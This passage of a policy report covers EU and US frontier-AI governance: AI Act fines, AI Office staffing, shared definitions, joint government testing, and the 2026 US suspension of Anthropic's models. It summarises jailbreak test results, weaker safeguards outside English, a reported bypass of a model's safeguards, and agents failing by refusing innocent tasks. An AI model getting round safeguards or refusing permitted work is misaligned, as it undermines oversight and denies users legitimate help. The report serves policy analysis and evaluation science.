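For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million applies instead, so a laboratory with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover. Christoph puts the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

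Other published figures for fines come from different parts of the Act. The 7% limit mentioned in the Reuters interview with Virkkunen applies to prohibited practices such as social scoring. Article 101, which governs fines on model providers, also applies the 3% limit to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model. Christoph gives the limit for these failures as 1% or €7.5 million, but that limit is in Article 99 and applies to misleading answers given to national authorities and certification bodies. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore be fined as much for an incomplete reply to the AI Office as for a breach of the safety duties.

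California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes. For the same company, the maximum for 100 violations would be $100 million, a sixth of the European maximum, counting a dollar as equal to a euro. California's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

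These sums alone are too small to deter a leading company. A state lawsuit could still hurt the company by bringing internal documents into court and worrying investors and customers, so the difference in deterrence is smaller than the difference in fines.

Maximum fines also poorly predict what the European Commission will do. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Before the Commission can fine a model provider, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the company can then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

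### Dialogue first, with a small staff

The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that it had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. In June, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported a similar figure of 40 people working on AI safety, and The Next Web put the enforcing unit at 36. Even if everyone in the compliance and safety teams worked on the August requests, there would be fewer than two and a half people per company that received one.

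The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would enlarge the office by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

Outside experts fill some of the gap. The scientific panel has 60 members, and the European Commission convened its special meeting in October to discuss models escaping control, whether people can still monitor them, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise the office on testing. The press release also announced new secure channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for firms that build on other companies' models. After the wiki incident, these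 channels look especially useful because the office cannot rely on developers to notice every problem or report it promptly.

Before the enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's leaders urging them to act "with confidence and resolve". SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". To deal with the staff shortage, she proposed concentrating on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological weapons and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of them yet.

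In its guidance on the new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It notes that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Talks can also settle technical questions faster than a legal case, and engineers may speak more freely when the Commission is not preparing a fine. Virkkunen cited earlier talks as the reason the first security requests did not go to every provider.

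Dialogue works best when companies believe that the Commission will go further if it has to. The record so far is better than critics feared in July. The AI Office sent formal requests within a month of gaining its powers, and when voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic fell short, it demanded more. Opening formal proceedings would be harder, because a small office would be testing disputed law against two well-funded companies while President Trump threatens to retaliate for European fines on American technology firms.

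## Agreeing on common terms, tests and recognition

European and American officials have tried to bring their approaches closer by defining terms together, testing models together and, for some ordinary products, accepting each other's safety checks. Their joint list of AI definitions, in place by 2024, has had little effect on law. Joint testing has taught government institutes a good deal about measurement but little about the most dangerous models. Accepting each other's checks is the hardest of the three, because neither the EU nor the United States issues a certificate for frontier models that the other could accept.

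### The joint list of definitions

In 2021 the EU-US Trade and Technology Council promised only to seek a mutual understanding of trustworthy AI. Its *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) turned that promise into a work programme, with one expert group for shared terms, one for international standards and measuring tools, and one for tracking AI risks. The two sides planned a public online collection of methods for measuring trustworthiness, a tracker of existing and emerging risks, and tests that both could use.

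None of this required either side to change its laws. The officials acknowledged in the roadmap that they might disagree about who should be responsible for assessing risk and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures.

The experts finished a list of 65 terms by May 2023. They explained in the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* that they were not aiming for "complete harmonisation". They left out terms that legislators were still debating, to avoid interfering.

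That autumn the experts asked outsiders for comments and received 34 contributions in four weeks. In the second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's list, from April 2024, they added 13 terms and amended 24. They took the absence of comments on 24 of the original 65 terms as a sign of emerging consensus, but this is weak evidence because people seldom write to a government about a definition that doesn't affect them.

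One of the additions was "AI system", the term that determines what a general law on AI covers. The agreed definition is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions, to meet "explicit or implicit objectives". The experts took it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

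The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words. The main federal statute on AI research, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, uses older wording that refers to "human-defined objectives". The difference matters for modern models, which learn much of their behaviour in training without anyone specifying every objective. California's SB 53 uses the newer wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", which makes it closer to EU law than to the federal statute on this point. The OECD had already supplied this wording, so the Council mostly recorded an existing agreement.

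To define "trustworthy AI", the experts began with a European expert group's three conditions, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They then added the qualities listed in a framework by the US standards agency, NIST, including safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. Combining the two lists avoided an argument over which qualities matter most. The joint definition has little legal force in Europe or the United States, because the AI Act names trustworthy AI among its aims without defining it, and NIST's framework is voluntary.

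The 37 new and amended terms do not include "frontier model", "systemic risk" or "catastrophic risk". Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany rely on the missing terms to decide who has duties and what those duties are, and they wrote their own definitions.

### After the last meeting in Leuven

The Council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The joint statement, published by the White House (2024), announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute to share scientific information on benchmarks, risks and technological trends. Ministers also presented the updated list of terms. The statement's section on AI did not mention a finished collection of measuring methods or a risk tracker, which the roadmap had proposed 16 months earlier.

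The Leuven meeting was the Council's last ministerial under President Biden, and the Trump administration did not convene another in 2025. The two sides negotiated their August 2025 trade statement through other channels. The United States has pursued technology diplomacy through new groups, such as the signatories of the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains.

There has been little public record of the dialogue between the two offices since January 2025. Their clearest remaining link is an international network of government testing institutes, whose ten members include the EU and the United States. The American institute, now CAISI, hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Technical contact has therefore lasted longer than the Council, but the network works on the science of measurement, not on aligning the two sides' rules.

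### British and American tests

The UK and the United States made faster progress because they began with a practical task. They signed an agreement on AI safety in April 2024 and planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model, according to Claims Journal's *US, Britain Announce Formal Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024). They also considered exchanging staff.

In November 2024, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their next joint test, which they carried out before o1's release on 5 December. This showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model if its developer agreed.

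The partnership continued after the change of president. In September 2025 the two governments signed a wider technology agreement that "strengthens and refocuses" the two institutes' work, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The institutes' tasks include exchanging best practice in metrology, the science of measurement.

Companies have also helped to connect the two institutes. OpenAI describes working with both on attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes similar partnerships with both. A developer can give the two institutes the same version of a model, which makes their findings easier to compare even when they work separately.

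Britain has since extended this approach to other allies, including Australia. Under a May 2026 agreement, the two countries' institutes share research findings and information on frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*.

### The international network's exercises

The US Commerce and State departments launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had the same members when it met in Seoul in July 2026.

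Members have published three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Models | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages | Institutes got different scores from the same tests |
| **February 2025** | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English |
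| **July 2025** | Two models as agents for fraud and data leaks; two more for hacking | About 1,500 tasks involving fraud or sensitive data, in nine languages; two sets of hacking tasks | Agents handled tasks safely less often than chatbots had in the previous exercise |

The February exercise gave the most detailed results on safeguards. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. They do not say which model was which. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

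The models were not always safest in English. On privacy, one model's rate of acceptable responses was about 8% lower in English than in its best language, and the other's was about 14% lower. A government that tested only in English would still have missed problems in other languages.

The institutes also asked another AI model to grade the answers and compared its judgements with those of human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. In these cases, the tested model often began with a warning but then helped anyway, and the AI grader treated the warning as sufficient. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on someone else's hair, the model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI grader passed the answer, but the human grader failed it.

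UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the July exercise, the highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for agents using one model and 35% for agents using the other. Some earlier tests of conversation had produced rates of about 99%, but the models and tasks were different, so the gap does not measure how much more dangerous agents are. Some failures were also harmless, because graders failed agents for refusing an innocent task outright as well as for leaking private data.

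These exercises provide little evidence about the severe risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul. Members mostly chose models whose weights anyone can download, so they did not need access to a company's newest system. They tested whether models could hack, but not whether they could help with biological weapons or escape human control. They said their main aim was to improve testing methods.

The American role shrank over the three exercises. The US institute helped lead the pilot and helped analyze hacking tests in the second exercise, but the United States was not listed as a participant in the third. The AI Office became more active and was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

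The participating countries did not have an equal say. In the February exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration" because the records do not show that Kenya had any right to choose the models or repeat the test. Kenya had a larger role in July, when it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. The criticism also matters for recognition, because a government that cannot repeat a test has to accept the result without checking it.

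### Why the same test gave different results

In a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 on the same school mathematics problems, and their scores initially differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write while reasoning and to the way the software found the final answer in that text. After the teams compared their code and corrected the problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

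The reading test produced a wider gap. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. The British and American teams reported margins of error of less than half a point, so random variation could not explain the difference. The teams had given the model different instructions. The Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent more time improving the wording, while the other two teams used basic instructions.

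The scoring method helps to explain why instructions matter. The test uses an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "Paris" and the model writes "It was Paris", recall is 1 because the whole correct answer is there, but precision is one third because only one of the three words matches. The F1 score is therefore 0.5. Telling the same model to answer in as few words as possible would raise its score to 1 without adding to its knowledge.

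The institutes could correct the mistakes that caused the mathematics gap, but the reading gap came from a choice about how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and neither approach was wrong. If a law had set a limit of 80 points, the model would have been above it in Washington and below it in London and Singapore.

Agents bring in more choices. Before the July exercise, testers had to decide how many attempts an agent would get at each hacking task. If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding in one attempt, and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

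1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent with a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This matters to a government because an attacker may need only one success. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models each succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of one set of 79 hacking tasks.

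Changes to the prompt also affected the score. Adding instructions to reason step by step lowered one model's average on those tasks from 67.5% to 62%. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks that models failed, so testers may have underestimated what the models could do.

The published accounts differ on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In UK AISI's summary, higher temperatures reduced the accuracy of Model F and barely affected Model E. Seah and colleagues report the opposite. The labels are probably swapped in one account. This is a small error, but it shows why governments should share their data as well as their conclusions.

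Law and culture can also change the correct result. The Canadian graders in the February exercise found a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the testers had included as an example of infringement. Helping with the request was lawful in Canada, where copyright in Eliot's work expired in 2016. Britain and the EU protect most works for 70 years after the author's death, and Eliot died in 1965, so the same answer could be unacceptable there.

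### Guidance on testing in 2026

The members responded by working on common methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that shared instructions and software, the British institute's Inspect, had already made the February hacking tests quicker to review. The members didn't have to agree on regulation to get this benefit.

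In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It also narrowed its mandate to measurement, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. Britain became its coordinator for 2026.

The members published eight points of agreement in February. Most are standard scientific practice, such as stating the purpose of a test, reporting uncertainty and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists open questions. The members disagreed about how flexible a report template should be, and had not decided how much evaluators should disclose when details could help someone misuse a model. Both questions would matter if one government wanted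 to rely on another's tests.

The network's first full guidance followed in July at the Seoul meeting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that testers always score outputs the same way but adapt their instructions to the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do should find the instructions that work best for that model. Under this advice, Singapore was right to correct its mathematics score, but the institutes could have had good reasons to keep their different approaches to the reading test.

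The guidance draws on both American and European work, building on a NIST draft and citing the EU Code of Practice's requirements for valid and repeatable tests. But it covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and does not explain how to interpret the results. It leaves out the methods most useful for judging severe risks: attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

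Members take part for different reasons. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" and wanted the network's methods to "reflect American values". Members can still agree on how to count a model's correct answers, but these differences could make it harder to agree on which risks to test for or what result should worry a government.

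### How mutual recognition works for ordinary products

Mutual recognition usually means accepting another country's checks without accepting its rules. For example, under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, an approved American laboratory can test radio equipment against EU requirements and certify it. European authorities accept the certificate, so an American company that wants to sell the equipment in Germany doesn't have to pay for a second check there.

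In a related arrangement, European and American regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, so they don't have to send two teams to the same site.

Such arrangements need requirements that an inspector can check, a legal reason for the check, and enough trust between regulators. They also work best when the product stays the same after certification. Even then they can fail. For example, the electrical safety part of the 1998 agreement never worked as intended because American regulators would not accept European bodies' checks on the same terms.

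### What governments could recognise for frontier models

Frontier models meet few of these conditions. The EU, California and New York all leave developers to assess their own models and do not require a certificate from an outside body. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI issues such certificates.

The EU's central requirement is also hard to turn into a standard test. A laboratory can check a radio against a set limit on interference, but the Code sets no such limit for how often a model may complete a hacking task. A company may also change a model's safeguards, tools or instructions after release, which can make earlier test results less useful.

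Recognition could work better in other parts of the AI Act. Some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric systems, may need a check by an approved outside body. The Act allows bodies in other countries to do this work if their governments have an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, an American laboratory could check a face-recognition system, but that check would not cover whether the model behind a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

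For frontier models, governments could more usefully recognise each other's test evidence. Suppose CAISI found that an unreleased model could not complete a simulated attack on a company's network. The AI Office would need to know which version CAISI had tested, whether the safeguards were on, which tools the model had, and how many attempts it made. With that information, European officials could rely on part of the work and repeat only the tests they doubted. They would still decide for themselves whether the developer had met its duties under EU law.

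The Code already allows this, because the outside reports that developers pass on to the AI Office could include a British or American government evaluation. A 2026 report by the research organisation RAND also favoured shared testing. The simplest next step would be a common report form that records the details behind a score, so that the AI Office could interpret an American or British result without reconstructing the test.

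Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the form. European officials cannot give much weight to a reassuring American result if the benchmark behind it is classified or CAISI does not share the evaluation. Britain, which still publishes its results, may find it easier to share evidence with the EU.

### California's clause and the trade statement

SB 53 allows a limited form of recognition within the United States. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. California treats a developer that meets this standard as having met the state's incident-reporting duties, but a developer that declares this and then fails to meet the standard violates state law.

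The clause does not require the federal standard to include a report to California, so the state could lose direct notice of some incidents. In return, companies would avoid reporting the same event twice. California can also designate federal guidance, so Congress would not have to pass a law first. So far, no federal law specifically requires developers to report such incidents.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so a company that used it would still have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports under SB 53. The clause also applies only to federal standards. If the EU and California both required a developer to report an incident its model had caused, a report to the EU's AI Office would not satisfy California, even if it arrived sooner and contained more detail. California's legislature could extend the clause to foreign rules, but the EU would have to change its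 own arrangements before it could accept a Californian report in return.

The EU and the United States have been more ambitious about cybersecurity. In their joint trade statement of August 2025, they envisaged a mutual recognition agreement in this field. It would suit connected products such as routers and cameras, for which the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules and sometimes requires outside checks. The agreement might also help with audits of the data centres that store a model's weights. It would not establish whether the model could carry out a cyberattack, because a secure product can still contain a model with dangerous abilities.

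### Company frameworks in place of a treaty

Governments arguably don't need a formal agreement, because companies are already combining different governments' rules. A developer usually trains one model for many markets, and maintaining separate safeguards for each would be expensive. If the EU demands stronger protection against biological misuse, the developer may apply it everywhere. Americans could then benefit without Congress or a state legislature adopting the rule.

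OpenAI's combined framework for California and the EU supports this argument. It uses one term for both sides' legal concepts of large-scale risk, something the Trade and Technology Council's experts did not attempt. A single set of instructions may be more useful to a company's engineers than a diplomatic statement.

But a common document does not guarantee the same protection, as the missing manipulation tiers in OpenAI's published version show. Other companies use different thresholds and tests, so even if each company has a single framework, governments still cannot easily compare them. A developer can also keep a product out of Europe instead of applying European safeguards worldwide.

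Company frameworks also cannot make governments cooperate. OpenAI can give Brussels and Washington the same evidence, but it cannot require either to accept the other's tests or share a classified result. A framework gives customers and other governments less assurance than a treaty would, because the company can rewrite it on its own.

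## Giving allies access to the most capable models

Even if Europe and the United States agreed on how to test a model, Europeans might not be allowed to use it. American companies build most of the strongest models, and in June 2026 the US government ordered one of these companies, Anthropic, to cut off all foreign users from its two most capable models. Access returned within three weeks. European officials have since sought assurance that it will last, but by early December 2026 neither side appeared to have announced a scheme to provide it.

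### Why access became a safety question

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. If the code that controls a power station has a weakness, a security team can use the model to find and patch it, but an attacker can use the same model to find it and write a program that exploits it. Both uses rely on the same ability, so a developer cannot remove the dangerous one without losing much of the useful one.

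The developer can, however, choose who gets the model first. If defenders have it a few months before everyone else, they can repair some flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos, whose preview version had completed the British institute's simulated network attack in April. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected organisations early access so they could scan their own systems. By early June the programme had about 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The members included health, communications, power and water organisations.

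Countries don't benefit equally from this head start. When an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, a hospital in Lisbon is safer once it installs the patch. But American companies are unlikely to scan the booking system that a local contractor wrote for that hospital. Patches can also put users who are slow to install them at greater risk, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix.

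The EU therefore wanted Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the EU negotiated an agreement with Anthropic in early June, but Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, published on 17 June, says the two sides were still in talks when Anthropic withdrew the model, and that they planned to meet again that week. Both accounts could be right if the two sides had agreed in principle but not on the details.

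### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

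Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June US officials used export-control powers to order the company to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so such an order can affect an office in Ohio as well as one in Berlin.

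The government did not publish the directive, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The apparent aim was to stop foreigners from using the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic could not limit the shutdown to foreigners because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address or payment card may suggest a customer's location, but not their nationality. A business customer may also have thousands of employees using the model, or build it into a product for the public. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, so European defenders lost their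 best tool but could still use weaker ones.

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, but later that day Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about extending Mythos access to partners abroad. On 1 July, Fable 5 returned worldwide and Anthropic announced that it had restored access to Mythos. Foreign partners' access therefore depended partly on talks between the company and Washington, even without a formal restriction.

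The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

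### Arguments over the directive

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It argued that withdrawing a model over such a narrow problem would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. In its own tests, less capable models could reproduce the results in the Amazon report.

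Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund. Critics said the order had pushed allies away and weakened their common defence against cyberattacks.

The government said much less in public. A White House official said the White House had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still addressing its security concerns about the model, according to *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Defenders of the directive can reasonably argue that officials who hear of a way past a powerful model's safeguards may have to act before they know how serious it is, and may be unable to explain their reasons without helping attackers. The government did get a stronger filter and earlier access to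 future models.

The public evidence favors the critics, who say the response was excessive. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to play down the problem. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

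Even if the problem was serious, restricting access by nationality is hard to defend, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. Suspending Mythos for foreign partners also did little about a weakness in Fable's safeguards, because the main protection for Mythos was the selection of its users. The government probably used export controls because they were the quickest power available. No federal statute gives it a general power to recall an AI model from American customers.

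The next order could be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, Washington could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans, and would then face less pressure at home to restore access.

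### Trusted partners and the G7

The European Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said on 15 June that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

On the sidelines of the G7 leaders' dinner in Evian, France, that evening, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick discussed a plan for "trusted partners" with European diplomats. Close allies would get privileged access to the newest American models, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, so the basic form of the scheme was not yet settled.

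Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, made the European case on 17 June to an audience that included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. She pointed out that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. She said it was therefore in both sides' interest that people and companies "can safely use the best AI models". A successful attack on a European bank could also harm American ones.

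The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI went further at a working lunch with the leaders, calling for a US-led coalition with binding safety standards, shared rules on access to advanced models, and chip controls that exclude adversaries, according to the German Marshall Fund. Such a coalition would also benefit the companies commercially, because foreign customers are less likely to rely on a product they could suddenly lose.

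The voluntary US testing framework also provides for "trusted partners", but it does not publicly guarantee that allies will be among them. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June showed that the problem extended beyond Anthropic.

By early December, there was still no public sign of a finished trusted-partner scheme. The G7 talks had shown that Washington would consider exceptions for allies, but European users had gained no known right to an explanation, notice or continued service.

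### The draft AI partnership

In the week after the summit, EU ambassadors received a briefing on a broader American proposal, a one-page draft declaration on an AI partnership. 李, in *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系，聚焦监管协调与供应链安全*, relays American press reports that the draft covers three areas:

- regulation that favours innovation;
- cooperation on developing and exporting the AI "stack", meaning the chips, computing services, models and applications that work together;
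- joint efforts to encourage investment in both directions.

Some member states feared that the partnership would mainly promote American AI products. As reported, none of the three areas guarantees access to models. The lack of such a guarantee was the main problem that the June shutdown had exposed for Europeans.

The wording on regulation is loose enough for both sides to accept. The Commission could argue that the AI Act already favours innovation because clear rules make customers more confident. The Trump administration would probably expect lighter rules. If Washington later made access depend on its own interpretation, the EU might have to weaken its safety law to keep the tools it uses for cyber defence. The reports do not describe such a condition, but European negotiators have good reason to negotiate access and regulation separately.

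### Pax Silica

The EU has made more formal progress with Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chip factories. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed for the EU on 25 June, 13 days after the export-control directive.

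Sweden and Finland had already joined Pax Silica, and the Commission saw a single EU signature as a way to prevent a split among member states. France was among the strongest sceptics. It called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). The Commission said the declaration was a political statement and not legally binding.

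Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, welcomed the signature, according to Brussels Report (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind the initiative, described the government's work "in lockstep with our private companies" as an American strength. Europeans who had just lost access to two American models could also see such close cooperation as a risk.

Membership in Pax Silica does not protect a country from losing access to a model. Sweden and Finland were members on 12 June, and their citizens lost access to Fable along with everyone else. The initiative deals mainly with the supply of materials and equipment and with keeping sensitive technology from rivals, so a government can be a full member without being promised access to any particular model.

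Washington has also used the initiative to promote its views on regulation. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours growth over strict AI rules, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The United States then tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to the draft's vague definitions, its terminology on superintelligence and the risk to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Ten governments signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists the UK among them, but not the EU or any of its members. The signatories proposed five working groups, including ones on adopting advanced AI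 and on technology security.

The Financial Times expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the AI supply chain security declaration later that week, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). It is unclear whether they did. The declaration did not create a common list of controlled technologies or binding export rules. The working groups could eventually discuss access to models, but the signatories have so far agreed mostly on principles.

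### Europe's own plans

The Commission had adopted its Technological Sovereignty Package in early June, before the shutdown. The package is meant to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology and includes a proposed second Chips Act to strengthen semiconductor supply. The shutdown gave the package's supporters a vivid example of this dependence, and Virkkunen urged the EU to adopt the measures quickly. But chip factories take years to build, and a reliable chip supply is not enough to produce a model as capable as Mythos.

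A second plan, the Commission's July Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, addresses access more directly. It aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Commission cannot make the US government keep a model available, but better evaluation could help in negotiations, because European agencies could judge for themselves whether a reported weakness justified a shutdown.

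Some governments are already changing suppliers for their most sensitive work. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also chosen a European alternative. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to move national security data gradually to its own systems while businesses continue to use American ones.

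### How an access scheme could work

As the June directive shows, a trusted-partner scheme would first have to define a partner. Approving whole countries would be simple and would cover small hospitals and town councils, but it would also cover criminals who live there. Approving organisations one by one is safer, but it favours large ones that know how to apply. A scheme could combine the two methods by letting organisations apply only if their country has been approved.

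The rules would also have to cover which of an organisation's staff may use the model. Suppose a Dutch electricity company joins the scheme and employs engineers from India and Turkey. If only Dutch citizens may use the model, the company has to run the nationality checks that Anthropic could not. If the approval covers everyone on its security team, the company can control access through its existing staff accounts and background checks.

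No single body is well placed to do all the vetting. A developer can monitor how customers use a model, but it has a commercial interest in approving them. US intelligence agencies may know that a hostile state has infiltrated an applicant, while ENISA or a national cyber agency is more likely to know which local companies run essential services. European agencies could nominate partners, the developer could check their security, and the US government could have a fixed period to object. That period would have to be short, because a head start of a few months is of little use if approval takes most of it.

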